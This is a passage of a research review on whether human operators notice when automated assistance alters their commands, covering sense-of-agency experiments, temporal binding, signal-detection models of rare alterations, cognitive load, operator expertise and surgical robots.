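Wen and colleagues attribute the increase to "goal-directed inference", in which people reason backwards from success to control. In their statistical model, assistance raised control ratings only by improving performance. The simpler version of the model was guaranteed to fit the data perfectly because it allows every possible path between the variables. They also acknowledge that they can't establish that performance or felt control caused the other, because they measured both. Performance can't fully explain the ratings either. With assistance at 400 milliseconds,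 participants did at least about as well as they did unaided at 100 milliseconds, but they rated their control lower.

The result at 100 milliseconds is odd because the ratings stayed the same even though the program ignored nearly a third of participants' commands. Wen and colleagues argue that participants could predict the dot's response well at this delay, and therefore judged their control by comparing prediction with result. That comparison should have revealed many mismatches and lowered the ratings. Perhaps the ignored presses were mostly small adjustments that participants didn't care much about.

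After the last trial, Wen and colleagues asked participants how many times a command had seemed invalid, and whether they had noticed a rule about when this happened. Only one person had noticed that the dot often failed to respond while it was heading for the target. This is weaker evidence of failed detection than it seems, because a participant could have noticed dozens of key presses that did nothing without working out what they had in common. The question about invalid commands measures detection more directly, but Wen and colleagues don't report the answers.

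The experimenters had also told participants beforehand that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control. This gave participants an explanation for any key press that had no effect, and little reason to look for a pattern or mention one. The sample was also small, so one in 17 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 29%.

Each participant completed 30 assisted and 30 unassisted trials. That would have been enough to measure detection properly, but Wen and colleagues did not ask about ignored commands after each trial.

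### From slight help to full automation

In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) varied the strength of the assistance, which was either on or off in the dot experiment. They ran two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. The computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre of the bar (the tracking error) by a fixed percentage. This is blending in which the agent always aims at the centre of the bar, and the level of automation is the agent's share of control, α.

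When the joystick alone would have put the cursor 60 pixels off centre, participants saw it about 40 pixels off at 33% automation, 6 pixels off at 90%, and on the centre at 100%. In two obstructive conditions, α was negative and the computer made errors larger, so 60 pixels became about 80 at −33% and 100 at −66%.

Ueda and colleagues didn't tell participants about any of this. After each trial, participants rated both their control and their performance from 1 to 7. The comparisons with unassisted trials came out as follows:

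| Automation | Control rating | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|
| −66% | Lower | Lower |
| −33% | No reliable difference | Lower |
| 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | No reliable difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No reliable difference | Higher |
| 95% | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | Lower | Higher |

Participants thought they were doing very well at 95% and 100% automation, so poor results can't explain why they felt less in control. A likelier reason is that the cursor hardly responded to them. A joystick movement that would have moved the cursor 100 pixels without assistance moved it 10 pixels at 90% automation, 5 at 95%, and none at 100%.

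Ueda and colleagues explain the drop with the comparator model. Participants had practised without automation, so they could roughly predict where the joystick should have put the cursor. The further the visible cursor was from that position, the less they felt they were controlling it. In a follow-up analysis of the second experiment, larger gaps went with lower control ratings, which fits this explanation. The gaps grew partly because participants' own steering seems to have worsened as automation increased. This makes sense, because they could correct only the errors they saw, and the computer was hiding most of them.

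The experiment does not establish 90% as a general limit on how much an agent can do before people feel it. Ueda and colleagues tested no level between 90% and 95%, and they expect the turning point to differ between machines. They suggest it might be higher for a vessel like a tanker, whose slow response makes the result of each command hard to predict.

Ueda and colleagues also designed the trials to keep participants from discovering the automation. They hid the cursor for the first five seconds of each 16.6-second trial, and participants had to start tracking without seeing it. Otherwise, at full automation, participants would have seen the cursor move before they moved the joystick. The cursor also disappeared if participants stopped moving the joystick for more than a second, so they couldn't let go and watch it carry on without them. Operators of real machines can often see whether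 the machine moves before they give a command or after they let go, so they should find heavy automation easier to discover. Ueda and colleagues don't report asking participants whether they noticed the automation, so the drop above 90% automation shows that people felt less in control, but not that anyone suspected a program.

The null result for 33% obstruction also does not show that mild obstruction leaves felt control intact. The control rating was 0.44 standard deviations lower than on unassisted trials, and the difference would have been statistically significant without the correction for multiple comparisons (with it, p was 0.08). Participants rated their performance clearly lower, so they saw the larger errors. They may have blamed themselves, since a cursor that exaggerates a person's mistakes looks much like the cursor of a slightly worse player.

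### Taking credit for known help

People take credit even for help that they know about, so participants in these experiments could have noticed the program overruling them without rating their control any lower. Their ratings are therefore not clear evidence that they overlooked the program.

Wen and colleagues describe a computer game that Metcalfe and Greene used in *Metacognition of agency* (2007). Players moved a box with the mouse to catch falling Xs and avoid falling Os. In the "magic" condition, a near miss counted as a catch. Players' judgements of their own control followed their scores, even when they knew that much of the improvement had come from outside. The magic condition changed only the scoring, so it did not alter players' commands as an automated agent does. Wen and colleagues also note that players in these experiments did better when the mouse was less turbulent, which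 makes it hard to separate the effect of doing well from the effect of having more control.

Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017), whom Ueda and colleagues cite, tested this more directly by telling participants about the computer's assistance. The assistance still increased how much control participants felt, so telling people does not seem to remove the effect on control ratings, at least in this kind of task.

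If people who know about the assistance also give high control ratings, a high rating can't show that someone failed to detect it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a participant's control rating depends 60% on how well the trial went and 40% on how closely the dot followed their commands. An unassisted trial scores 5 for the result and 8 for following commands, so its rating is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2. An assisted trial scores 8 for the result and 5 for following commands, so its rating is 6.8. The participant rates the assisted trial higher despite fully registering that the dot didn't always follow their commands, and could answer correctly if asked whether it had ignored any.

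The result with informed participants also does not show that they could tell which trials were assisted. A driver can know that their car has lane-keeping assistance and still not notice when it corrects the steering.

### Help that people can see or feel

Automation can also reduce people's feeling of control. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast Wen and colleagues' result with several experiments in which this happened. In one, participants in a flight simulator had to steer away from another aircraft. As the level of automation rose, the computer first chose the new heading, then also entered it, and finally carried out the whole procedure while the participant watched. The more the computer took over, the less participants felt that they had avoided the collision themselves.

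They would almost certainly have noticed a computer doing steps that they no longer had to do. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' participants kept using the controls throughout and could easily credit a good result to their own key presses.

Wen and colleagues suggest that automation would probably strengthen operators' sense of agency if it improved their performance without their awareness. Pagliari and colleagues accept that an illusion of control may help keep operators engaged, but say that creating one raises ethical questions. They also cite work suggesting that people pay more attention to events they feel they control. If so, an operator with an illusion of control might watch the machine more closely but have less reason to suspect that an agent is involved.

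Physical assistance gives the operator an extra cue. In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (2020), Endo, Fröhner and colleagues had 22 people move a motorised handle to one of three targets. In separate blocks of trials, the motor pushed the handle towards the correct target, towards a wrong one, or not at all. Each push came shortly after the movement began, lasted 300 milliseconds and peaked at 10 newtons (roughly the weight of a litre of water). The cursor on the screen followed the handle after a delay.

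Participants rated their agency highest when the machine did nothing, at 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated it 0.68 when the machine gave a helpful push and 0.56 when it pushed in the wrong direction. Endo and colleagues emphasize that people reported stronger agency when the machine helped, but this is true only compared with the wrong push, and that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

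This differs from the dot experiment, perhaps because the helpful push didn't make the movements quicker, which left participants with little improvement to take credit for. They could presumably also feel the push in their hand. The questionnaire asked only about the cursor, so it doesn't show how many noticed the push or understood what it was for.

### The dispute over temporal binding

Because people's ratings depend so much on how well things go, some researchers prefer to measure temporal binding, in which a shorter perceived interval between an action and its outcome counts as a sign of stronger agency. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which participants moved a mouse to a target and clicked on it while the computer helped them aim. A tone followed each click, and participants estimated the interval between the two. They still showed binding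 with mild help, but medium and high levels of help reduced it significantly.

These participants knew that the amount of help varied, so the experiment can't show whether they would have detected it unprompted. The measurement is also indirect. Participants judged the time between their own click and the tone, but the computer helped only with aiming and affected neither the click nor the tone. In a similar joystick experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan, which Limerick and colleagues also review, binding weakened as the computer took more control, but only when participants missed the target. A good result may therefore influence binding no less than it influences control ratings.

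The two measures also don't always agree. Endo and colleagues' participants underestimated the cursor's delay by 78 milliseconds on average with a helpful push, 56 with no push and 47 with a wrong one. Taken at face value, this means they felt more agency with help than without it, but they rated their agency higher without help. However, the push had no significant overall effect on the delay estimates.

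Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, found a clearer conflict. In two online experiments, participants had to stop a growing circle before it turned red, either alone or alongside a virtual partner called Bobby, a program that could also stop it. Le and colleagues analysed only the trials on which the participant had stopped the circle, and compared two measures:

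| | Control rating (out of 100) | Reproduced interval as a share of the true one |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, alone | 69 | 98% |
| First experiment, with Bobby | 63 | 91% |
| Second experiment, alone | 72 | 89% |
| Second experiment, with Bobby | 62 | 84% |

With Bobby, people said they had less control, but their shorter intervals suggested more agency. In the second experiment, Le and colleagues added trials on which Bobby watched but couldn't act. On those trials, neither measure differed reliably from working alone. The evidence for the difference in binding is weaker than for the difference in control ratings. Across both experiments, the binding data were only about three times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none, compared with more than a thousand times for the control ratings.

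Le and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect how people consciously divide up responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly they connect an action with its effect. Participants might have felt this connection more strongly with Bobby because they chose to act when they could have left the job to it. The experiment doesn't test detection, because Bobby never altered anyone's command and participants knew when it could act. It does give another reason to treat control ratings with care, since participants still rated their control at 32 out of 100 when they merely watched the circle stop by itself.

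Researchers also disagree about whether binding measures agency at all. Early experiments suggested that it does, because people judged the interval to be shorter than it was after a voluntary action and longer after an involuntary one. But Le and colleagues cite experiments that found binding between a cause and its effect when nobody had acted intentionally, which fits Synofzik and colleagues' objection that binding reflects perceived causation. Another experiment found similar binding after voluntary and involuntary movements, although later work contradicts this. Defenders of binding say it can still indicate agency if experimenters compare conditions with the same causal structure. Le and colleagues included the self-stopping circle partly for this reason.

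An experiment by Obhi and Hall, which Limerick and colleagues review, makes it hard to use binding as a measure of attribution. Participants shared the task of producing tones with a hidden partner, and the experimenters told them who had caused each tone. When the partner was human, participants showed binding whether or not they knew that they had caused the tone. When the partner was a computer, they showed no binding, even for tones they knew they had caused. This result is also hard to reconcile with the stronger binding that Le and colleagues found with an artificial partner.

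Experimenters can't use binding, whatever it measures, to tell whether an operator noticed an agent, because a weaker binding effect could mean that the operator detected the agent, that the machine's response felt less closely connected to the action, or that the operator missed the target.

### A robot whose adaptation people noticed

The closest thing to a counterexample is a test of CRAFTT, a system for a robot that feeds people. It uses a camera to track the person's facial expressions, head movements and gaze, and adjusts how fast the arm approaches and how far from the mouth it stops. Tsakona and Demiris had 26 people without motor impairments try both the adaptive robot and one that behaved the same way throughout, without telling them that either version adapted. At the end, they asked participants which version they would keep using, and why.

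In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) concluded from the answers that participants had detected the adaptation. One participant said that the robot seemed to understand them and changed how it acted when they reacted. Gupta and colleagues considered 15 comments relevant to the robot's responsiveness, and 13 of these connected that responsiveness with feeling in control.

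This is good evidence that some people can notice an agent's adjustments without being warned, but it doesn't give a detection rate. Nobody asked participants directly whether the robot had adapted, and Gupta and colleagues don't report how often people described the fixed robot as responsive, which would serve as the false-alarm rate. Participants also had to choose between two versions they had tried, so they had reason to look for a difference.

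They gave the robot no commands either, so it had none to alter. They could watch the arm come towards their face without having to separate its behaviour from the effects of their own steering. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each failure to turn came during a stream of key presses, many of which worked.

The two experiments also set different standards for noticing. Wen and colleagues counted people as noticing if they could say when the dot ignored their commands. Gupta and colleagues accepted a general impression that the robot was responding. They reported that only some of the people who preferred the adaptive robot recognised that its behaviour was connected to their own reactions, while others called their preference intuitive or a gut feeling. Fewer of the robot's users would have counted as noticing under Wen and colleagues' standard, and more of the people steering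 the dot might have counted under the looser one.

The comments also show that people can notice an agent while feeling in control. One participant, who could not give the robot commands, said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions." This person apparently felt in control because they noticed that the robot adapted.

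## How speed, frequency and cognitive load affect detection

Most participants in the experiments so far had only one task, and many had their commands altered every few trials. Operators of real machines may work faster, do several things at once, and go for hours before an agent changes anything important. These conditions should make alterations harder to notice. Experimenters have directly tested whether cognitive load impairs detection, but in studies of speed and frequency they mostly measured how much control participants felt they had or how well they did the task.

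### Correcting before noticing

Speed can mean the pace at which the operator gives commands, how briefly an alteration lasts, or how soon the machine responds. Pace matters because people start reacting to a change with their hands well before they can report it.

Castiello (1991), in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, asked people to grasp an object that sometimes shifted just as they began to reach for it. They had to correct the movement and call out "Tah!" when they became aware of the shift. The first sign of a correction, an early peak in the hand's acceleration, came after 107 milliseconds, and the call came after 420 milliseconds. In control experiments, participants were no quicker to correct the movement or call out when that was their only task, so neither task seems to have delayed the other.

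Awareness probably came somewhat before the call, because starting to speak takes time. The lag also depends on what changes. When the object seemed to expand suddenly, the call came only 150 milliseconds after the hand's correction (Castiello, 1991, *Measuring time to awareness*). This lag may have been short because the hand responded later, not because awareness came sooner.

Both experiments measured how quickly participants detected a change in the target, not in the effect of their own commands, and the participants knew to look for it. An operator who has to notice that an instrument is moving slightly too slowly will probably take longer.

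At 40 words a minute, the slowest speed Logan and Crump accepted in their typing experiment, a typist presses a key about every 300 milliseconds. A typist who needs 420 milliseconds to report a wrong letter has pressed one more key by then, or two more at 80 words a minute. Operators working at this pace may notice that something went wrong but struggle to tell which command the agent altered. Their hands may also have started correcting the error, leaving less of it to see.

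In Knoblich and Kircher's drawing experiments, people who drew faster needed a proportionally larger change in speed before they noticed it. If an agent slows an instrument by 2 mm/s, an operator should therefore notice more easily during slow, careful work than during a quick movement.

An alteration can be shorter than the lag between correction and awareness and still be noticed, just as people can report a camera flash that ended before they could speak. A longer alteration gives the operator more evidence, though perhaps only up to a point. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, studied how people detect faults in a machine they are steering or watching. They argued that evidence of a fault builds up over time, but that the operator's idea of normal behaviour gradually shifts towards the faulty behaviour. Detection should therefore be most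 accurate after an intermediate length of time.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that one second of evidence would give an operator a d′ of 1 without adaptation, and that the mismatch fades exponentially as the operator adapts, with a time constant of τ seconds. If the operator gives equal weight to everything perceived over t seconds, then

d′(t) = τ(1 − e^(−t/τ)) / √t

With τ = 10 seconds, d′ peaks at about 2.0 after 13 seconds, then falls to 1.3 after a minute because most of the later evidence is noise. The decline depends on the operator weighting all the evidence equally. It would be much smaller for an operator who remembered that the first few seconds were odd and discounted the rest.

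The delay between a command and its result affects how much control people feel. In the experiment where a program ignored some key presses, Wen and colleagues found that this hidden help raised control ratings only at the longer delays. In a later experiment by the same researchers, reported in *Divided Attention and Processes Underlying Sense of Agency* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2016), a dot obeyed every key press, but average control ratings still fell from 6.9 out of 9 at a delay of 100 milliseconds to 5.7 at 400 and 4.0 at 700. Neither experiment tested whether delay affects how well people can tell altered commands from unaltered ones.

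### Help timed to human reactions

If an agent acts just when the operator would have acted, the operator may mistake its action for their own. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025), in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, tested this with 20 people who had no limb difference. Participants wore a harness that let them close an on-screen gripper by moving one shoulder, as some users of prosthetic hands do. When the object in the gripper began to slip, they had to stop it as quickly as possible.

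In seven of the eight conditions, a robotic reflex helped close the gripper. It began between 0 and 600 milliseconds after the slip and tightened the gripper by 8 millimetres over the next 200 milliseconds, which was enough to stop the object without the participant's help. The computer added this movement to whatever the participant did, so the alteration varied only in timing. A motor transmitted the grip force back to the shoulder, so participants could feel the robot's contribution.

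Without help, participants took a median of 380 milliseconds to react. Immediate help shortened the object's fall by an average of 25 centimetres. Help after 500 milliseconds shortened it by 2.5 centimetres, and help after 600 milliseconds brought no reliable improvement.

Participants answered questions about control and responsibility, and their agency scores generally rose as the help came later. Scores seemed to peak at 400 to 500 milliseconds, close to participants' own reaction times, but Davis and colleagues did not test the delays against one another. There was only weak evidence that scores fell again when help came after a participant's usual reaction time (p = 0.06). At every delay, scores were lower with help than without it.

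Participants also rated how much assistance they had received, which is closer to a measure of detection. They gave higher ratings at every delay than in the unassisted condition, so most of them noticed the robot's help regardless of its timing. Of the delays tested, about 500 milliseconds produced the lowest ratings. A few participants reported strong agency and failed to identify the help when it came near their own reaction time.

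Davis and colleagues contrast their results with earlier experiments on tapping a screen and braking a car, in which well-timed help improved performance without reliably reducing participants' sense of agency. Participants in those experiments received no explicit physical feedback about the agent's actions. The prosthesis users felt the gripper tighten, which probably made it harder for them to see the whole movement as their own.

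The ratings don't show whether someone would notice a single assisted grasp. Participants had tried both immediate help and no help beforehand, and they rated each condition only after at least 20 trials. If one trial gave a d′ of 0.5, combining 20 independent trials would give 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2. Someone could therefore be fairly sure whether a block of trials was assisted while being unsure about each trial.

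Noticing the robot also didn't guarantee that participants understood it. The computer started the help at a fixed time after the slip, whatever they did. But when help came after 600 milliseconds, several said that the robot was responding to their movements. Participants also thought this late help had improved their performance.

Help is most useful before a person can react, but the person then has no action of their own to mistake it for. This makes it hard for designers to help people without disturbing their sense of agency.

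### Frequent errors

Research on how often robots make errors has mostly measured how error frequency affects the work. In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Krishnan and Li, 2023), 13 people used a remote robot arm to sort three objects into boxes. In the shared-control version, participants moved the arm close to an object or box, then pressed a button to let the robot do the precise grasping or placing. In the supervisory version, the robot did the sorting, and participants watched for errors and corrected them.

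The robot made errors in one, two or three of the six actions needed to finish the task. It chose the wrong object or box on some trials, and missed its grasp or put the object down in the wrong place on others. With three errors, participants generally took longer, moved the arm further and did more physical work. An estimate of cognitive workload based on pupil size and eye movements didn't change reliably.

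Twelve of the 13 participants preferred the supervisory version when errors were occasional. When errors were frequent, five still preferred it and five preferred to do everything by hand. Participants disliked errors that took more effort to correct, and 12 said they would rather use the robot's help when it fumbled objects than when it chose the wrong ones.

In Lin and colleagues' study, participants completed 156 trials on which the experimenters had planned at least one robot error. Only 12 ended in failure, meaning that the participant let an error through or made one themselves. Participants must therefore have caught or avoided the robot's errors on most of these trials. The study didn't report a detection rate, and one can't be calculated from the number of failures because some participants avoided errors by switching to manual control.

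These errors were also easier to notice than most alterations in shared control. When a robot picks up a red object instead of a green one, the mistake is visible and the person isn't moving the arm. Even in the condition with the fewest errors, one action in six went wrong, far more often than operators would tolerate from many machines.

### Rare alterations and false alarms

The rarer alterations are, the less likely a report of one is to be correct. The surgeon in the first section's example, with a d′ of 1, reported 69% of altered movements and 31% of unaltered ones. Suppose that surgeon makes 10,000 movements and the agent alters 100 of them. The surgeon correctly reports 69 alterations but raises 3,069 false alarms, so about 2% of the reports are correct.

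In general, if p is the proportion of altered commands, H the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate, the proportion of correct reports is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)FA)

The same surgeon's reports become much less trustworthy as alterations become rarer:

| Altered movements | Correct "altered" reports |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 69% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |

The surgeon could reduce false alarms by reporting a movement only when the evidence is very strong, but would then miss more alterations. If the agent alters 1 movement in 100, the hit rate has to be 99 times the false-alarm rate for half the reports to be right. To also catch half the alterations, the surgeon would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, which requires a d′ of 2.6.

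An operator may therefore miss rare alterations without being inattentive or careless. Silence is also hard to interpret, because an operator may have suspected an alteration and reasonably dismissed it as a false alarm.

Alterations that come in runs are easier to catch. If the agent alters ten movements in a row, and the surgeon can combine ten independent pieces of evidence, d′ rises from 1 to about 3.2. An unbiased surgeon judging each run of ten would then catch 94% of altered runs and raise false alarms on 6% of unaltered ones. But if only one run in 100 is altered, just 14% of the surgeon's reports would be right. If the surgeon instead reports an alteration only when the evidence is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average for unaltered runs, about 55% of reports would be right, and the surgeon would still catch three-quarters of the altered runs.

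In practice, the surgeon wouldn't know where a run began, and the evidence from successive movements might not be independent. The calculation still suggests that an agent that rarely acts will be much harder to catch if each intervention is brief than if it is long.

Few of the detection experiments resemble this situation. *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, for example, had alterations on three-quarters of its trials.

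### A second task

That walking experiment also contains a direct test of cognitive load. In one of the two blocks, the 14 participants counted backwards in sevens from 200 while walking towards a target and watching a virtual body copy their movements. They stopped counting only to say whether the virtual body had moved as they had. Averaged over the blocks with and without counting, their answers were as follows (the d′ values are rough because they come from group averages):

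| Deviation | Trials judged altered | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4% | – |
| 5° | 8% | 0.3 |
| 10° | 27% | 1.1 |
| 15° | 54% | 1.8 |
| 30° | 93% | 3.2 |

Counting made participants miss more deviations of 10 and 15 degrees but had no reliable effect at 30 degrees or on unaltered trials. The detection threshold rose from 14.7 to 16.7 degrees, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Kannape and colleagues concluded that cognitive load interferes with awareness only when the evidence is ambiguous.

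The same pattern could appear if counting simply made people more reluctant to report a mismatch. Suppose the noise in their impressions had a standard deviation of 9.1 degrees, which roughly fits the table, and counting raised their criterion by 2 degrees without affecting sensitivity. Their reports would then change like this:

| Deviation | Reports without counting | Reports while counting |
|---|---|---|
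| 0° | 5% | 3% |
| 10° | 30% | 23% |
| 15° | 51% | 43% |
| 30° | 95% | 93% |

The largest changes would again be at 10 and 15 degrees. False alarms would fall by only two percentage points, or about half a trial per participant. The experiment was too small to detect that drop, so it can't distinguish reduced sensitivity from greater caution.

These results count against the idea that cognitive load only adds noise. If participants had kept the same criterion in degrees, extra noise would have pushed their answers towards 50% at every angle, so they would have reported more of the 10-degree deviations and raised more false alarms. Instead, they reported fewer of these deviations, and false alarms didn't reliably change. Perhaps people who are counting give less weight to a mismatch or check for it less often.

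Counting also slowed participants down, from 3.8 to 4.3 seconds per walk, so they noticed less despite having more time to watch the display. But they corrected for the deviations equally well, by an average of 7.7 degrees while counting and 7.6 degrees otherwise. An experimenter or supervisor who saw only how well they walked could not have told that they were noticing fewer alterations.

Cognitive load has a less consistent effect on how much control people feel they have. In a 2016 experiment, Wen and colleagues had 18 people steer a dot for ten seconds while remembering either three or seven digits. Participants moved the dot wherever they liked on half the trials and had to steer it into a square as often as possible on the other half.

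Remembering seven digits lowered the average control rating from 5.9 to 5.5 when there was no target. When there was one, it had no reliable effect on the rating or on how often the dot reached the square. Wen and colleagues conclude that comparing an action with its effect requires attention, while judging control by success probably doesn't. This matches the prediction from cue integration that busy operators rely more on how well the work is going.

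Their explanation fits the difference between the two conditions, but the ratings don't show that load made people worse at comparing. If it had, one might expect participants remembering seven digits to be less able to tell short delays from long ones, and so to rate them more alike. Wen and colleagues found no reliable change in the gap between those ratings. Load may instead have made people less confident of their control at every delay. The dot obeyed every key press, so the lower ratings were not correct detections of interference.

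Wen and colleagues found that a heavier memory load reduced how much control people felt, but they cite another experiment in which temporal binding was stronger when people couldn't focus their attention on a specific event. If temporal binding measures agency, divided attention strengthened people's sense of agency in that experiment.

### Steering compared with watching

Operators also have to decide how much work to leave to the agent. Handing over more of the steering reduces their load, but it may deprive them of evidence that the agent has changed.

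Wickens and Kessel began with two earlier experiments that gave conflicting results on whether steering a machine helps people notice when its behavior changes. Laurence Young found that people who only watched a display took two to five times as long to notice a change in a machine's response as people who were steering. Ephrath found that people in a landing simulator missed more faults, and noticed them later, in directions they were steering themselves than in directions they weren't. Ephrath's task was more demanding, so Wickens and Kessel wondered whether workload explained the conflicting results.

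In one study, five people either steered a cursor after a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. At times the cursor began to respond differently to the controls. Participants detected these changes faster, and only slightly less accurately, when they were steering. Adding a second tracking task made detection worse in both cases, but making that task harder didn't worsen it further.

In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens followed this up with 18 male students (16 according to the abstract), with separate groups for steering and watching. Normally, the position of the control stick mostly set the cursor's speed. After a change, it mostly set the acceleration, so participants had to anticipate much further ahead to keep the cursor steady. They pulled a trigger when they noticed a change. Kessel and Wickens counted both hits and false alarms, which makes this one of the better measures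 of detection in machine control.

People now detected faults clearly faster and more accurately when steering than when watching, and the difference on the combined score was about five times as large as before. The second task again reduced detection, somewhat more for people who were steering, which could help explain why Ephrath's busier participants did worse when steering. But steering was still better than watching with the second task, so workload alone doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Ephrath also changed the aircraft's path rather than its response to the controls, and people may notice those faults in different ways.

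Wickens and Kessel attribute the advantage of steering largely to information from the hand. As people adapt to the new response, they move the stick differently and can feel themselves doing so. This is somewhat at odds with Kloss and Kunde's finding that people became more sensitive to touch on the drawing hand only after they had noticed a change on the screen. Perhaps large, repeated adjustments to a stick are easier to feel than a gradually shrinking circle, or perhaps the information helps even when people aren't attending to the hand.

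People who had practiced steering noticed more when they later only watched than people who hadn't, so information from the hand can't be the whole explanation. Practice at watching gave people no lasting advantage when they began to steer. Kessel and Wickens think steering teaches people more precisely how the machine should respond to a command, and that people can use this knowledge even when an autopilot gives the commands.

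These results suggest that operators in shared control should practise with the agent switched off before they use it. They also suggest that faults may get harder to notice as the agent takes a larger share of control, because the operator's role becomes more like watching an autopilot. Neither experiment tested intermediate shares of control or used an agent that altered participants' commands.

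Operators would probably also detect changes less well at work than in these experiments. Participants in the second experiment trained for a whole day, including practice with the changed response. Each two-and-a-half-minute trial then had about five changes. When participants correctly reported one, the cursor went back to normal, which gave them prompt confirmation that few operators get.

### Experience

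Experienced operators should know better what a machine normally does, but they may also be more willing to let odd behaviour continue. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Participants could intervene once in each of four scenarios by giving the robot a new point to head for. Everyone saw the same recorded behaviour until they intervened.

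The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who tended to wait until nearer the point where the robot failed. Some novices said they intervened because the robot had stopped or was close to a wall. One experienced participant described giving it time to recover on its own. Waiting often helped. The intermediate and experienced groups improved the robot's performance, but after novices intervened, it covered no more ground on average than it would have alone.

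Jiang and colleagues measured when people intervened, not when they noticed a problem. An expert who sees the robot hesitate and decides to wait, for example, has noticed the problem before intervening. The evidence is also weaker than the reported statistics imply, because the analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions (four from each of 27 people) as independent, although each person's four decisions were presumably related.

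Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of their performance. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. An operator's certainty about whether the machine is behaving normally may therefore be weak evidence of how well they can tell.

In shared control, an experienced operator might similarly notice an alteration, judge it harmless and carry on. An experimenter who counted only complaints or manual corrections would record this as a miss. The operator might also stop noticing alterations because long use has made them seem normal. Jiang and colleagues' participants gave the robot no continuous commands for an agent to alter, so their results can't show which happens more often.

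### When the factors combine

None of these experiments varied speed, frequency and load together while an agent altered people's commands. Adding up their separate effects could be misleading, because load may impair detection more when alterations are rare.

Suppose a second task lowers an operator's sensitivity (d′) from 2 to 1.5. If alterations are common and the operator is unbiased, the hit rate falls from 84% to 77%. If alterations are rare and the operator has become cautious, with a criterion 2.5 standard deviations above the average for unaltered commands, it falls from 31% to 16%. The same loss of sensitivity makes the cautious operator miss about half of the alterations they would otherwise have caught. An experiment with frequent alterations would therefore understate how much the second task impairs detection when alterations are rare.

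## Studies in surgery

Surgical robots constantly alter the surgeon's commands. With a teleoperated robot such as the da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console, watches a camera view from inside the patient and moves two hand controllers. Software converts these hand movements into instrument movements. In *A comparison of assistive methods for suturing in MIRS*, Fontanelli, Yang and Siciliano described the surgical robots of their time as fully under the surgeon's control, with no autonomy or assistance. Yet these robots commonly shrink the surgeon's movements and filter out tremor. The description makes sense only if such changes count as properties of the instrument, like the length of its handle.

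### From the hand to the instrument

Motion scaling makes the instrument move less than the hand. At a ratio of 3:1, moving the hand 30 millimetres moves the tip 10 millimetres. Surgeons usually choose the ratio themselves, so they know about the scaling, but they judge the result on a magnified screen. At fivefold magnification, the tip appears to move 50 millimetres.

If an agent halves the instrument tip's movement from 10 to 5 millimetres just as the camera moves closer and doubles the magnification, the tip still appears to move 50 millimetres on the screen. The surgeon could discover the change only by noticing that the tissue looks twice as large and that the tip should therefore have moved farther across the screen.

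Tremor filtering exploits the fact that tremor is faster than most deliberate movements. A simple filter with a cut-off frequency of f_c keeps this fraction of a movement that repeats f times a second:

1 / √(1 + (f/f_c)²)

The tremor filter also delays slow movements by about 1/(2πf_c) seconds, where f_c is the cut-off frequency. With a cut-off of 5 cycles a second, it leaves about 45% of a tremor at 10 cycles a second and adds a delay of 32 milliseconds. Lowering the cut-off to 2 cycles a second leaves 20% of the tremor but raises the delay to 80 milliseconds. At 10 mm/s, the tip then trails the hand by 0.8 millimetres. The surgeon feels nothing unusual, and a lag this small is hard to see.

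Other systems limit where the tool may go, some by cutting the power at a boundary and others by pushing back on the surgeon's hand. In *Haptic Shared-Control Methods for Robotic Cutting* (2020), a stiff virtual spring in the hand controller keeps the user from moving the scalpel sideways, so the user steers the cut much as a driver steers a car. A softer spring keeps the controller aligned with the robot.

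A virtual boundary that surgeons can feel may still be too soft to protect the patient. Drobinsky, Lindemann and colleagues, in *Usability of Haptic Volumetric Assistance for Surgical Navigation Tasks*, found that virtual boundaries reduced violations if they were stiff enough. A surgeon who pushes against a virtual spring with 4 newtons would feel the same 4 newtons whatever the spring's stiffness, but would go 4 millimetres past the boundary at 1 newton per millimetre and only 0.4 millimetres past it at 10 newtons per millimetre.

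In research systems, an agent may also steer. Imperial College London's *Human-Robot Adaptation in Shared Control for Surgical Robots* proposes a da Vinci controller that infers the intended movement from the force of the surgeon's hand. Surgeons could know that such an agent was active without knowing how it had affected a particular movement.

| Alteration | What the surgeon can know, see or feel | Use |
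|---|---|---|
| Motion scaling | Usually chooses the ratio; sees the tip move less than the hand | Clinical |
| Tremor filtering | Knows of it from training; sees a steadier tip | Clinical |
| Automatic stop at a boundary | Knows of it; the tool stops, but the reason may be unclear | Tried in patients |
| Boundary that pushes back | Feels resistance in the hand | Clinical in some orthopaedic robots; research in others |
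| Steering by an agent | May know that it is active; often sees only the combined result | Mostly research |

### Touch, moving tissue and the camera

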